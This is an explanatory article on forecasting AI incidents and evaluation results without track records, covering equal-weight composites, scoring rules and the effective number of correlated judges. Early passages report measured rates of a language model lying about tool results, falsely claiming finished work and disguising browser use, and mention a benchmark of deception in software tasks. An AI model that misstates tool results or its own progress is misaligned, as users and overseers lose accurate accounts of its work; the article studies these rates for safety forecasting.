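# Forecasting AI incidents and evaluation outcomes without historical track records

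## Predicting failures before any have been recorded

Forecasting AI incidents and evaluation outcomes means estimating how often an AI system will cause harm, or what result it will get on a test. Insurers and weather services make comparable estimates from long records of similar cases. Someone forecasting the behaviour of a new AI model usually has no such record, or one that fits the model badly, and must use other evidence, such as expert opinion, ratings of the model's features or the behaviour of its predecessors.

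In March 2026, shortly before OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking, a language model for ChatGPT, a team at the company forecast how often the model would deceive its users. One of the 20 behaviours they tracked was "lying about tools", in which the model misstates what a search engine or other tool returned, or invents a result. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) forecast 198.2 such replies per 100,000 and later counted 206.8 in real use. The rate for the previous model, GPT-5.2, was 65.0, so they had closely predicted a threefold rise. Their forecast was much less accurate for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 and counted 35.2.

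The figures above come from a version of the forecasts that the team froze on 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes, so they are not strictly pre-release forecasts. The team had registered a first set on 6 March, before the release. The "lies" are replies that another language model, following fixed instructions, labelled as lies.

### Three ways to lack a track record

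A track record is a set of past predictions of the same kind whose outcomes are known. Often there is none because the event has never happened. Regulators still ask for estimates. Companies that sign the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for makers of the most advanced models, agree to estimate the probability and severity of large-scale harms before they put a model on the market. They may answer in percentages or in words such as "moderate". For a catastrophe that no model has yet caused, they have no cases to count. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) labels this stage "no evidenced occurrence" and warns that it reflects the limits of detection and reporting. An empty record may mean that the system is safe, that few people have used it, or that the harm went unnoticed.

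For other harms there are plenty of cases, but nobody knows how much use lay behind them or how many more went unreported. As Abraham and colleagues explain, a raw count mixes three quantities:

recorded incidents = amount of use × harms per unit of use × share of harms reported

If reported incidents rise from twenty last year to forty this year, the system could be twice as dangerous, have twice as many users, or be getting twice as much press attention. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) adds that reporting may decline as AI becomes routine and single failures stop being news. Telling these explanations apart requires data on use, which for most AI harms does not exist or is not public, according to Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*. Self-driving cars in California are a rare exception, because companies testing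 them there must report every collision within ten days and their total mileage every year.

OpenAI had a different problem. It had good records, with known amounts of use, but they described earlier models. GPT-5.2 claimed to have finished work that it had not finished in 256.0 replies per 100,000, and GPT-5.4 did so in 259.1, so copying the old rate would have given a nearly perfect forecast. Doing the same for lying about tools would have given a forecast that was wrong by a factor of three. A forecaster could not have told from the old rates alone which ones would carry over.

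### Terms

The *target outcome* is what the forecaster is trying to predict, such as an incident rate or a test score. Psychologists call it the criterion. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) uses the example of graduate admissions, where the target outcome was the rating that faculty members gave each student some time after admission. An *indicator* is something that forecasters can rate or measure beforehand and expect to vary with the target outcome. In Dawes's example, the indicators were an entrance examination score, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the student's college. An *equal-weight composite* puts the indicators on a common scale and adds or averages them with equal weight. For an AI system, the indicators might be ratings from 1 to 5, by experts or a language model, of how independently the system acts, how sensitive its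 data is and how little human supervision it has.

*Correlation* measures how closely two quantities move together. It runs from −1, where one always falls as the other rises, through 0 to +1, where they always rise together. *Validity* is the correlation between a predictor and the target outcome, so nobody can compute it until outcomes exist. This is easy to forget because other correlations are available from the start, such as those between two indicators or between two experts' ratings of the same system. These can be high even when validity is zero.

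The *base rate* is how often the target outcome occurs in a comparable group of cases. A forecaster who knows nothing else about a case should start there, but must first decide which group is comparable. GPT-5.2's replies were the obvious group for predicting how often GPT-5.4 would lie about tools, but the rate in those replies was less than a third of GPT-5.4's true rate.

### The right order and the right numbers

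A forecast can succeed in one respect and fail in another. Suppose a developer releases four models, and two forecasters each estimate the probability of a serious incident within a year.

| Model | Forecaster 1 | Forecaster 2 | Incident within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 50% | yes |
| B | 3% | 50% | yes |
| C | 2% | 50% | no |
| D | 1% | 50% | no |

*Ranking accuracy* is how well a forecaster orders cases from more to less likely, regardless of the probabilities assigned. Forecaster 1's ranking is perfect, since both models that led to incidents are at the top of the list. *Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Forecaster 1 is poorly calibrated, because the four probabilities add up to 0.1 expected incidents and two occurred. Forecaster 2 gave each of the four models a 50 percent chance, and two of them led to incidents. That is good calibration,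 though four cases are far too few to establish it. However, Forecaster 2's forecasts are useless for deciding which model to hold back.

The *Brier score* combines the two qualities in one number. For each case, take the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, written as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Square the difference, then average over the cases. For Forecaster 1:

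(0.96² + 0.97² + 0.02² + 0.01²) / 4 = 0.47

Forecaster 2 scores 0.25. Lower scores are better, so Forecaster 2 beats Forecaster 1 despite being unable to tell the models apart. A forecaster who ranked the models as Forecaster 1 did, but gave probabilities of 90, 90, 10 and 10 percent, would score 0.01.

The Brier score is a *proper* scoring rule, meaning that forecasters do best on average by stating what they believe. If the true probability is *q* and the forecaster states *p*, the expected score is *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)², which is smallest when *p* equals *q*. However, the score barely penalizes large relative errors about rare events. OpenAI's calculator-hacking forecast was too low by a factor of 21, but both rates are so close to zero that the error worsens the expected Brier score by only about 0.03 percent when each reply is scored separately. Williams and colleagues used a different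 proper rule, based on the logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome. Under that rule, the same error worsens the expected score by about 23 percent. Comparisons between forecasts of rare harms can therefore depend heavily on which score is used.

### Test results and incidents as targets

An *evaluation outcome* is a model's result on a defined test of its abilities or behaviour. *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026), a typical source of such outcomes, tests deception in software work. It collected 5,040 responses from seven models across six stages of a software project, in English and Chinese, under neutral instructions, promised rewards or pressure. A forecast of a model's deception rate on this test can be scored as soon as the run ends. The forecaster has to specify the version of the test, because the rates varied with the stage of work and the gap between the languages differed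 from model to model.

An *AI incident* is an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm, or nearly did. Incidents can be rare and reported late. Abraham and colleagues found 75 incidents with self-driving cars in more than ten years of records in the AI Incident Database, a public collection drawn largely from news reports. Those incidents were reported 170 days late on average.

People also disagree about what counts as an AI incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions now in use. If a chatbot recommends a fatal dose of a drug and a nurse catches the mistake, the event meets the AI Incident Database's definition, which covers near harm, but not the EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident", which requires actual harm. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, covers some events without any injury,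 such as a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

There is also no settled rule on whether a failure that recurs is one incident or many. Mengesha and colleagues searched the database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries for 2024, covering two cases, and twelve for 2025, which they estimated covered between 10,014 and 110,025 cases because some entries described whole groups of users. They propose specifying, before counting anything, which people or conversations are included, what they were exposed to, what kind of event is counted, and over what period. A forecast that leaves any of these unspecified can be impossible to prove wrong.

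OpenAI's target falls between incidents and test results. Like incidents, it concerns real use, but it has a fixed definition and a known number of replies, and the counting took weeks. A reply that misstates a search result may harm no one, so a good forecast of such replies is not a forecast of incidents. Test results are even further from incidents, because evaluators test for the failures they can think of, and Sidhu and colleagues stress that real-world use produces others.

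### Forecasting without outcomes to learn from

With plenty of past cases, a statistician would choose the indicators' weights by *regression*, which finds the weights that bring the weighted sum as close as possible to the known outcomes. This is impossible without known outcomes, and having only a handful helps little. Dawes reports that fitted weights may need 15 or 20 cases per indicator before they predict new cases better than equal weights do. With five indicators, that means 75 to 100 earlier models with known results.

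As a comparison for their own method, Williams and colleagues fitted a line for each type of disallowed content through three models, GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The line related each model's failures on difficult test prompts to its failure rate in real use. For help with non-violent crime, the line gave a forecast of 0.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4. The observed rate was 11.4, and the previous model's rate of 13.3 would have been a far better guess.

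Forecasters therefore use substitutes. The oldest is unaided judgement, in which someone who knows the field considers all the available evidence and gives a number. *Expert elicitation* is a structured procedure for getting such numbers from experts. Mengesha and colleagues rank it below direct measurement and estimates from partial data, and would give no estimate where the plausible range spans more than a factor of a hundred.

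A composite score requires less of the expert, who only rates the indicators, while a formula combines them. Dawes argued that people are good at picking out relevant facts but poor at combining them. Equal weights can work if every indicator points in the right direction. However, the resulting score may rank ten systems sensibly without showing whether the worst of them will fail once a year or once a day.

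*Pooling* means combining the probabilities of several people or models into one, usually by averaging, in the hope that their errors cancel. Errors they share do not cancel, so ten language models trained on much the same text might provide no more information than two or three independent judges. That smaller number is called their *effective number*.

Step-by-step risk models split a harm into a chain of events and multiply their probabilities. If an attacker tries with probability 0.2, gets useful help from the model with probability 0.1 and evades the safeguards with probability 0.5, the probability of harm is 0.01, provided that each probability is conditional on the earlier steps. Splitting the problem makes the assumptions visible, but it also multiplies the errors. If three estimates are each double the true value, the result is eight times too high.

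In *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI took past conversations, replaced the old model's reply with one written by the new model, and counted the failures. It reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. The method needs a large stock of real conversations, which outsiders seldom have, and it assumes that people will use the new model much as they used the old one. It also cannot be expected to measure behaviour rarer than one message in 200,000, and many harms that worry regulators are presumably rarer than that.

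The evidence on these substitutes is uneven. Mathematics can establish how much a composite loses by ignoring the best weights, or how much a tenth opinion adds when opinions are correlated, but only under assumptions that may not hold for AI. Studies of students and patients measured validity directly because the outcomes were eventually known, but their results may not carry over to language models. Incident records can be used to turn a ranking into a rate when the amount of use is known. Expert estimates of harms that have not happened can be tested only for agreement and consistency. Scored forecasts of evaluation results test ranking and calibration on AI itself, with test scores as the target. Predictions that developers check after release come closest to the question OpenAI asked in March 2026, but so far they cover few models and mostly common, minor failures.

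## How an equal-weight composite is built and why it can work

An equal-weight composite is the simplest substitute for a fitted model, and much of its behaviour follows from arithmetic. Dawes recommended it even for outcomes that nobody can measure. His example was a graduate school that wants students who will flourish in their profession. The school has no precise definition of flourishing, and even with one it would have to wait at least 20 years after the students finished their doctorates to measure it. But its staff expect intelligence and past accomplishment to help, and they have test scores and grades that measure both. Dawes's advice was to combine these measures with equal weights rather than read each file and trust an overall impression.

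Dawes thought that people are bad at combining facts. Experts can code what they find so that a higher number is a better sign, but then they have to weigh the numbers against one another. For example, one applicant may have an examination score of 750 and average grades of 3.3, while another has 680 and 3.7. Most judges would let a strength in one measure make up for a weakness in the other, but few know how many examination points a given difference in grades is worth. Dawes cites doctors whose overall severity ratings for Hodgkin's disease failed to predict survival, although a regression on the features they had coded did predict it. He proposes keeping the experts' coding and using a formula to combine the numbers.

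The argument depends on experts knowing whether each indicator is positively or negatively related to the outcome. Doctors and admissions committees had seen how many cases turned out before anyone tested their choice of indicators. People who rate new AI systems have seen far fewer outcomes, so we can only assume that they know this.

### Building the score

Suppose a forecaster wants to rank twenty AI systems by how often they will cause incidents. Experts rate each system from 1 to 5 on how independently it acts, how sensitive its data is, how closely people supervise it, how many outside tools it can use and how hard its actions are to undo. The forecaster can then combine the ratings using the method in Wainer's (1976) *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, which is to orient all the indicators in the same direction, standardize them and add them up. Wainer notes that the method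 also works when no measured outcome is available.

The supervision scale has to run in reverse, so that 5 means no supervision. A higher rating on any indicator should then go with more incidents, whatever the other ratings are. Dawes calls this relationship *conditionally monotone*. It need not be linear, so moving from 4 to 5 on independence might add far more risk than moving from 1 to 2, as long as no step up lowers the risk.

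Some indicators break this rule. Moderately capable systems might cause the most incidents, if people give weak systems nothing important to do and strong ones seldom fail. Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, points out that a relationship with a single peak is easy to recode. Here, the forecaster could score each system by how close its ability is to the most dangerous level, but would have to know what that level is. Wainer advises leaving out any indicator whose direction is unknown.

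Standardising means subtracting the group's average from each rating and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the ratings spread. Without it, the two applicants above would have totals of 753.3 and 683.7, and grades would hardly count. Suppose the standard deviation is 75 for examination scores and 0.25 for grades. The first applicant then leads by 0.9 standard deviations on the examination and trails by 1.6 on grades, so the second comes out ahead. Indicators that share a scale also need standardising. If ratings of independence run from 1 to 5 while nearly every system gets 3 or 4 for data sensitivity, independence will dominate the raw total. Standardising requires a group, so experts have to rate a new model alongside others.

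Dawes's favourite illustration of equal weighting was a 1974 dispute in Denver, where the police wanted to replace their round-nosed bullets with hollow-point ones. Civil liberties and minority groups objected, and both sides brought in ballistics experts. The psychologists Hammond and Adelman asked policymakers which qualities mattered in a bullet, and asked the ballistics experts only to rate bullets on those qualities: stopping power, risk of serious injury and risk to bystanders. The policymakers could not agree on weights, so Hammond and Adelman used equal ones. The city adopted the bullet they found, which had more stopping power and less risk of injury than the one in use.

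The Denver case is a good example of the division of labour but a weaker precedent for forecasting. Its weights expressed how much people cared about each quality, and an even split was a reasonable compromise, whereas a forecast of incidents has correct weights even if nobody knows them.

### The validity of the sum

How well such a score predicts depends on how valid the indicators are and how much they overlap. Each standardised indicator has a variance of 1. The variance of their sum is therefore *M*, the number of indicators, plus a contribution from every pair that moves together. With an average correlation of *r* between indicators, the pairs contribute *M*(*M* − 1)*r*. The covariance of the sum with the target outcome is the total of the single validities. Dividing it by the standard deviation of the sum gives the formula in a footnote to Dawes's paper:

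validity of the composite = (sum of the *M* validities) / √(*M* + *M*(*M* − 1)*r*)

Suppose each of the five expert ratings would have a validity of 0.3 if the incident rates were known. The numerator is then 1.5. If the ratings are uncorrelated, the denominator is √5 and the composite has a validity of 0.67. If they correlate at *r* = 0.3, the denominator is √11 and the validity is 0.45. At *r* = 0.8, the denominator is √21 and the validity is 0.33, barely better than a single rating. The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of indicators, each with a validity of 0.3.

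| Number of indicators | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.3 | *r* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| 20 | impossible | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| no limit | impossible | 0.55 | 0.34 |

The correlated columns level off because errors that the indicators share do not cancel. The ceiling is the validity of a single indicator divided by √*r*. Uncorrelated indicators have a different limit, which Hand (2006) derives in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*. Each indicator with a validity of 0.3 explains a separate 9 percent of the variance in the target outcome (0.3 squared), so no more than eleven can exist. A forecaster who lists twenty such indicators must be wrong about their independence or their validity.

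The denominator can never exceed *M*, so if the indicators' average validity is positive, the composite's validity is at least that high. The composite may still be less valid than the best indicator. The validity of 0.3 is only a guess until there are outcomes to test it against. If each indicator had a validity of 0.1 instead, the composite's validity at *r* = 0.3 would be 0.15.

### Why the weights often matter little

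Equal weights can work even if the five indicators are not equally important. The argument goes back to Wilks (1938), in *Weighting systems for linear functions of correlated variables*. As Wainer describes the theorem, if enough indicators point the right way and correlate positively with one another, practically any weights produce the same predictions. Statisticians call the general phenomenon the *flat maximum*. A graph of accuracy against weights has such a broad peak that a forecaster can use weights far from the best ones and lose little accuracy.

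Even when indicators are uncorrelated, a score with the wrong weights can correlate strongly with the correctly weighted score. In an example from Dawes's 1972 talk, the correct weights for four uncorrelated indicators are in the ratio 2:1:2:1, and someone mistakenly uses 1:2:1:2. The two scores still correlate at 0.80. McClelland (1978), in *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions*, calculates that with two uncorrelated indicators, an equally weighted score correlates with the correct one at 0.89 when the correct weights are in the ratio 3:1, and at 0.83 when the ratio is 5:1.

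Hand gives a lower limit on the correlation between an equal-weight score and a score built with any other non-negative weights. If each set of weights adds up to 1, neither score can have a variance above 1, so the correlation between them is at least as large as their covariance. When one set of weights is equal, that covariance is an average of the row averages in the table of correlations between indicators, so it cannot fall below the smallest row average. For five indicators that all correlate at 0.6, every row holds one 1 and four 0.6s, which average 0.68. The equal-weight score therefore correlates at 0.68 or more with the score from any other non-negative weights, including the unknown best weights if those are non-negative.

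The limit is conservative because averaging reduces the variances below 1. In this example, the true worst case is √0.68, or about 0.82, which occurs when all the weight belongs on a single indicator.

Wainer estimated the average loss from using equal weights. If the ideal weights for uncorrelated indicators are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.25 and 0.75, giving each a weight of 0.5 loses an average of 1/48, or about 2 percent, of the target's variance per indicator. (Wainer printed 1/96 because of an arithmetic error.) This result has limited scope because uncorrelated indicators with weights that large each explain about 27 percent of the variance on average, so four of them would together explain more than 100 percent, which is impossible. Few forecasters of AI incidents will have indicators that strong.

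The conditions that produce the flat maximum also limit how well the composite can predict. The table shows this for the five ratings, each with a validity of 0.3.

| Correlation between ratings | Lowest possible correlation between the equal-weight score and any other non-negative weighting | Validity of the equal-weight composite |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| 0.3 | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| 0.6 | 0.82 | 0.36 |
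| 0.8 | 0.92 | 0.33 |

Apart from rounding, the last two figures in each row multiply to 0.3, the validity of one rating. The choice of weights matters most when the indicators overlap little, because each extra indicator is then valuable and bad weights can waste it. The weights matter little when the overlap is heavy, since extra indicators then add almost nothing to the first.

### When equal weights are the best choice

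Equal weights are optimal under some conditions. *Aggregating treatment effects across multiple outcomes* (Lau, 2026) studies how economists combine several measurements into one index, such as an index of wealth based on ownership of cows, cars and televisions. If every measurement is an unbiased estimate of the same quantity, the errors are equally large, and every pair of errors has the same correlation, then equal weights minimise the variance of the combined estimate among all weights that add up to 1. The measurements are interchangeable in this case, so moving weight between them can only make the result noisier. For the same reason, equal weights give the highest possible validity when all the indicators are equally valid and all pairs are equally correlated.

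Real indicators will not meet these conditions exactly, but the forecaster may not know enough about their differences to improve on equal weights. A similar problem arises in averaging forecasts, where researchers call the persistent success of equal weights the "forecast combination puzzle". *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) suggests that equal expected performance is a plausible default assumption under uncertainty.

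Lau offers a further defence of equal weights for cases where the indicators may measure the wrong thing. In a two-indicator example, one estimate has a standard error five times smaller than the other. If both are unbiased, the best choice is to ignore the noisier one. If their combined bias might be as large as the noisier estimate's standard error, the weights that limit the worst possible error give the noisier one about a third. As the possible bias grows without limit, its weight approaches a half. Precision is therefore a poor reason to favour an indicator that may be measuring something irrelevant. For instance, a count of a system's tools is much more exact than a rating of how independently it acts, but the count may be irrelevant.

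Without outcomes, researchers can still calculate weights from the ratings themselves. A common technique, principal component analysis, chooses the weights that spread the cases out as widely as possible, but it can give negative weights to indicators that should count positively. Equal weights avoid this error because they are all positive. Lau re-examined an index of social distancing in Ghana made from six measurements, two of which had received negative weights. In one widely used statistics program, the estimated effect of cash payments on social distancing was positive or negative depending on which measurement came first in the list, and statistically significant at the 1 percent level either way.

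A rule that only adds has another advantage when new cases differ from old ones. *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World* (Lin, Hou and colleagues, 2026) considers a forecaster who has learned a curve or interaction from earlier cases. For example, independence and sensitive data may have been especially dangerous in combination. If that effect had a strength of 1 in the earlier cases and has a strength of 0.3 among the new systems, including it at full strength produces an error of 0.7, while leaving it out produces an error of 0.3. In this simple setting, the forecaster should drop any learned curve or interaction that keeps less than half its strength. Dropping these effects doesn't protect against a change in a straight-line relationship, so if independence stops predicting incidents, the composite will still count it.

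### Where adding goes wrong

Scoring an indicator backwards is the most direct way to damage a composite. If one of the five ratings with *r* = 0.3 is reversed by mistake, the validities sum to 0.9 instead of 1.5. The reversed rating also correlates at −0.3 with the others, which shrinks the denominator to √6.2. The composite's validity falls from 0.45 to 0.36. The mistake can be detected before any outcome is known, because the negative correlations are visible in the ratings.

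In a worse case, the error can't be seen in the correlations among the indicators. Developers might test their most independent and best-connected systems most heavily, and the experts might take heavy testing as a sign of danger. If testing actually prevents incidents, the indicator correlates at 0.3 with the other four but has a validity of −0.3. The denominator stays at √11, and the composite's validity drops to about 0.27, less than that of a single good rating.

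Leaving out a doubtful indicator lowers validity very little by comparison. The four remaining ratings have a composite validity of 0.44. Even for the milder kind of mistake, including the fifth rating raises the expected validity only if the forecaster is at least about 81 percent sure of its direction.

Near-duplicate items can lower a composite's validity by changing the weights unnoticed. Two uncorrelated indicators, each with a validity of 0.3, have a validity of 0.42 when added together. If the forecaster has the first one rated under four slightly different names, the composite has five items, four of them practically identical, and its validity falls to 0.36. Something similar happened in Denver, where the ratings for serious injury and for harm to bystanders were almost interchangeable, so equal weights on the three qualities gave about two-thirds of the total to what was nearly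 one quality. Anyone who builds a composite should check the correlations between items and merge near-duplicates before adding.

Weak indicators dilute strong ones. Suppose one rating has a validity of 0.6 and four others have 0.1 each, with all correlations between ratings at 0.3. The composite's validity would be 0.30, half that of the strong rating alone. Dawes ended his 1972 talk by leaving open how weak or redundant an indicator must be before adding it does harm. The threshold can be calculated for particular cases with the validity formula. A sixth rating added to the five in the running example, and correlated at 0.3 with them, must have a validity above 0.25 to help. If all six were uncorrelated, the threshold would be about 0.14.

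Hand, however, quotes the statistician Hoadley, who warned against making any variable dominant because its relationship with the outcome may change. A forecaster who relies on one strong indicator does better while it works but has no other indicators to rely on when it stops. Without outcome data, the forecaster can also only suspect which indicator is the strong one.

McClelland objected more fundamentally that the flat maximum depends on indicators not being strongly negatively correlated, and that in many decisions they are. Good qualities often trade off against each other, and people discard options that are worse in every respect, so among the remaining options, being better on one quality means being worse on another. McClelland simulated a range of typical trade-offs between two qualities and found correlations between −0.73 and −1. For the Denver bullets, the correlation between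 stopping power and safety was −0.98.

For two standardised indicators with correlation *r*, where the correct weights are *w* and 1 − *w*, the squared correlation between the equal-weight score and the correct one is:

((1 + *r*)/2) / (1 − 2(1 − *r*)*w*(1 − *w*))

When the correct weights are 0.75 and 0.25, equal weights capture 80% of the variance at *r* = 0 (the square root of 0.80 is the 0.89 mentioned earlier), but only 12.4% at about *r* = −0.93. McClelland adds that at this negative correlation, it is better to use the more important indicator alone whenever its correct weight is above 0.58.

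Release decisions could create the same pattern in AI. A developer might approve highly independent systems only if people supervise them closely, and relax supervision only for systems that do little on their own. Independence and lack of supervision would then be negatively correlated among released systems, though each makes incidents more likely when the other is held fixed. If independence should get three-quarters of the weight and *r* is −0.93, its validity is 0.98. The validity of lack of supervision is −0.85, because the unsupervised systems are the ones that do little. This indicator is therefore misleading when it gets equal weight, even though the experts have its direction right. If the experts had rated every system the developer considered, including those it rejected, the correlation might well have been positive.

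Adding ratings is the wrong rule when an outcome needs several conditions at once. For example, an attack might succeed only if the model is capable enough, the attacker can get access and the safeguards are weak, with a rating of at least 3 required on each. If one system scores 5, 5 and 2 and another scores 3, 4 and 3, only the second can be attacked successfully, yet its total is lower, at 10 against 12. Multiplying the ratings also puts the systems in the wrong order, with 50 for the first and 36 for the second. Ranking them by their lowest rating puts them in the right order, because the first system's lowest is 2 and the second's is 3.

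This is a smaller problem when the ratings are unreliable. A 2 for safeguards may be a misjudged 3, in which case the first system is in danger after all and its high scores elsewhere matter. Dawes and a colleague, Mark Gold, worked through a case with two conditions. With perfect measurement, the boundary between dangerous and safe cases is a sharp corner. As measurement error grows, the best boundary bends and eventually approaches a straight line, which is what adding produces. (They learned afterwards that Frederic Lord had already shown this.)

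Lin and colleagues describe a related effect for a single indicator, assuming normal distributions. If a rating correlates at 0.5 with the true state, the straight-line part of the relationship with the outcome keeps half its strength, the simplest curved part keeps a quarter, and the next simplest keeps an eighth. Noise makes complicated relationships harder to see without making them simple. A purely U-shaped relationship remains U-shaped however noisy the ratings are, so adding up the ratings would still miss it.

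### Redrawing the weights at random

A forecaster can test how much a ranking depends on equal weights by trying other weights. Dawes and Corrigan devised a procedure for generating random weights to compare them with experts' judgement. They fixed the direction of each indicator, drew a random number for each from a normal distribution, dropped the minus signs and used the results as weights on the standardised indicators. They repeated this 10,000 times for each dataset. A forecaster who only wants to see which systems change places in the ranking can use the same procedure without outcome data.

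Here are three of the twenty systems, with standardised ratings on two indicators.

| System | Independence | Data sensitivity | Equal-weight total |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| Z | −0.5 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Y | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

X is above Y on both indicators, so it ranks higher in every draw. X ranks above Z in 76 percent of draws, losing only when data sensitivity gets more than 2.5 times the weight of independence. Y and Z are nearly even, with Y ahead in 48 percent of draws. The forecaster can defend the claim that X is riskier than Y to anyone who accepts the ratings and their directions. Y and Z are best reported as tied unless there is an independent reason to think one indicator matters more.

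When one system matches or beats another on every indicator, as with X and Y, comparing them requires no weights. Dawes notes that in Denver all but eight bullets were inferior to some other bullet, and that any weighting would have chosen one of the eight. Such cases are worth looking for before drawing random numbers. They become rarer as indicators are added, because one system then has to match or beat the other on more of them.

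The check tests only the choice of weights. All 10,000 draws use the same indicators, ratings and directions, and all combine the ratings by adding them, so an indicator scored backwards stays backwards in every draw. The forecaster can extend the check by leaving out one indicator at a time, or by reversing those whose direction is doubtful, to see how much the ranking depends on each.

Even a ranking that survives all of this may have no validity. Suppose the experts know little about the systems and unknowingly rate all five indicators by how much they trust the developer. The ratings might then correlate at 0.8. Any score built from them with non-negative weights would correlate at 0.92 or more with the equal-weight score, so the ranking would look very stable. But if trust in the developer is unrelated to incidents, all of those scores have zero validity.

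## How much independent evidence correlated judgements contain

Ratings can agree closely because they reflect something real about the systems, or merely because they reflect trust in the developer, in which case they can predict nothing. A forecaster therefore has to ask why the ratings agree to judge what a sixth rating or a tenth expert would add.

### Why judgements agree

Some indicators share a real cause. Developers may give their more capable systems more tools, more freedom to act and more sensitive data, so ratings of all three would rise together even if the raters made no mistakes. If capability leads to incidents, each rating is evidence about incidents, and adding the ratings together averages out some of the noise. If it doesn't, the ratings share a cause that is irrelevant to incidents.

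Other correlations come from the rater. Someone with a good overall impression of a system may rate it well on everything, which psychologists call the *halo effect*. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured it in 12 language models that scored 977 Portuguese practice essays on five skills. The raw correlations between a model's scores for different skills ran from 0.48 to 0.79, but much of that was real, since good writers tend to be good at several skills. Adjusting for essay quality and judge strictness reduced the average correlation to 0.26. When six of the cheaper models scored each skill in a separate request, their median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16. On two sets of English essays, no model showed more halo than the worse of two trained people, although Sunkavalli regards this comparison as unsettled because an earlier version gave the opposite result.

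Related work supports rating one thing at a time. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) describes how a model's verdict on one criterion shifts with the other criteria in the same request. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses separate requests in its main runs to avoid halo, where an overall impression influences individual ratings. Five ratings influenced by the same impression count that impression five times, though they can still be useful because the impression may be accurate.

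Experts may also agree because they have read the same reports. If ten of them raise their estimates after reading a developer's safety report, the report should count as one piece of evidence, not ten, and if it is wrong, all ten will be wrong. Dividing the reading among them can help. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) describes an experiment in which giving each AI forecaster its own share of the evidence prevented the herding that occurred when they all had the same evidence.

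Language models trained on similar text share mistakes as well as knowledge, so their agreement is not always informative. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models often give the same answer when both are wrong, and that more accurate models make more similar errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, less than the best single model's 90.5 percent, even though at least one model answered correctly on 98.4 percent of them.

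### The effective number

The cost of shared errors can be calculated. Suppose *n* judges estimate the same quantity. Each judge's errors average zero across many cases and have variance σ², and the errors of any two judges correlate at *r*. The variance of the sum of the errors consists of *n* variances and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances, each equal to *r*σ². Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the average error:

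σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*

The average of *m* independent judges who are individually just as accurate would have an error variance of σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal and solving for *m* gives the effective number:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Ten judges whose errors correlate at *r* = 0.5 have an effective number of 10/5.5, or 1.8. Averaging them reduces the typical error by 26 percent, compared with 68 percent for ten independent judges. The effective number never exceeds 1/*r*, however many judges the forecaster adds.

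| Judges | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.3 | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 30 | 7.7 | 3.1 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| no limit | 10 | 3.3 | 2 | 1.25 |

The *r* in this formula is the correlation between the judges' errors, not between their judgements. Ten excellent judges will agree closely because they are all nearly right, but their remaining errors may be independent. The formula also assumes that the judges have no constant bias. If all ten overestimate every incident rate by the same amount, that bias doesn't change *r*, and averaging doesn't remove it.

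In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine language models from seven developers. The models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli compared their answers on 1,000 items with the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which gives an effective number of 2.2. If the errors had been independent given each item's difficulty, the models' majority vote would be expected to be right about 94 percent of the time. It was right 72.0 percent of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8 percent of the time. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong in 9.1 percent of cases, while the expected rate for independent judges was 0.02 percent.

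Some of those errors are defensible readings of ambiguous sentences, but ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, because the effective number was still only 2.7 on items where at least 80 percent of people agreed. Mixing models from different developers made little difference. Errors correlated at about 0.44 between models from the same developer and 0.39 between models from different ones, and a panel of the best model from each developer had an effective number of 1.9.

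A panel with a low effective number of independent votes can still be useful. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of models and prompts to judge product data for online shops. They amounted to about 2.6 independent votes, yet the panel did better than any of its members. Even a panel that does worse than its best member may be a sensible choice for a forecaster who has no outcomes and so can't tell which member is best.

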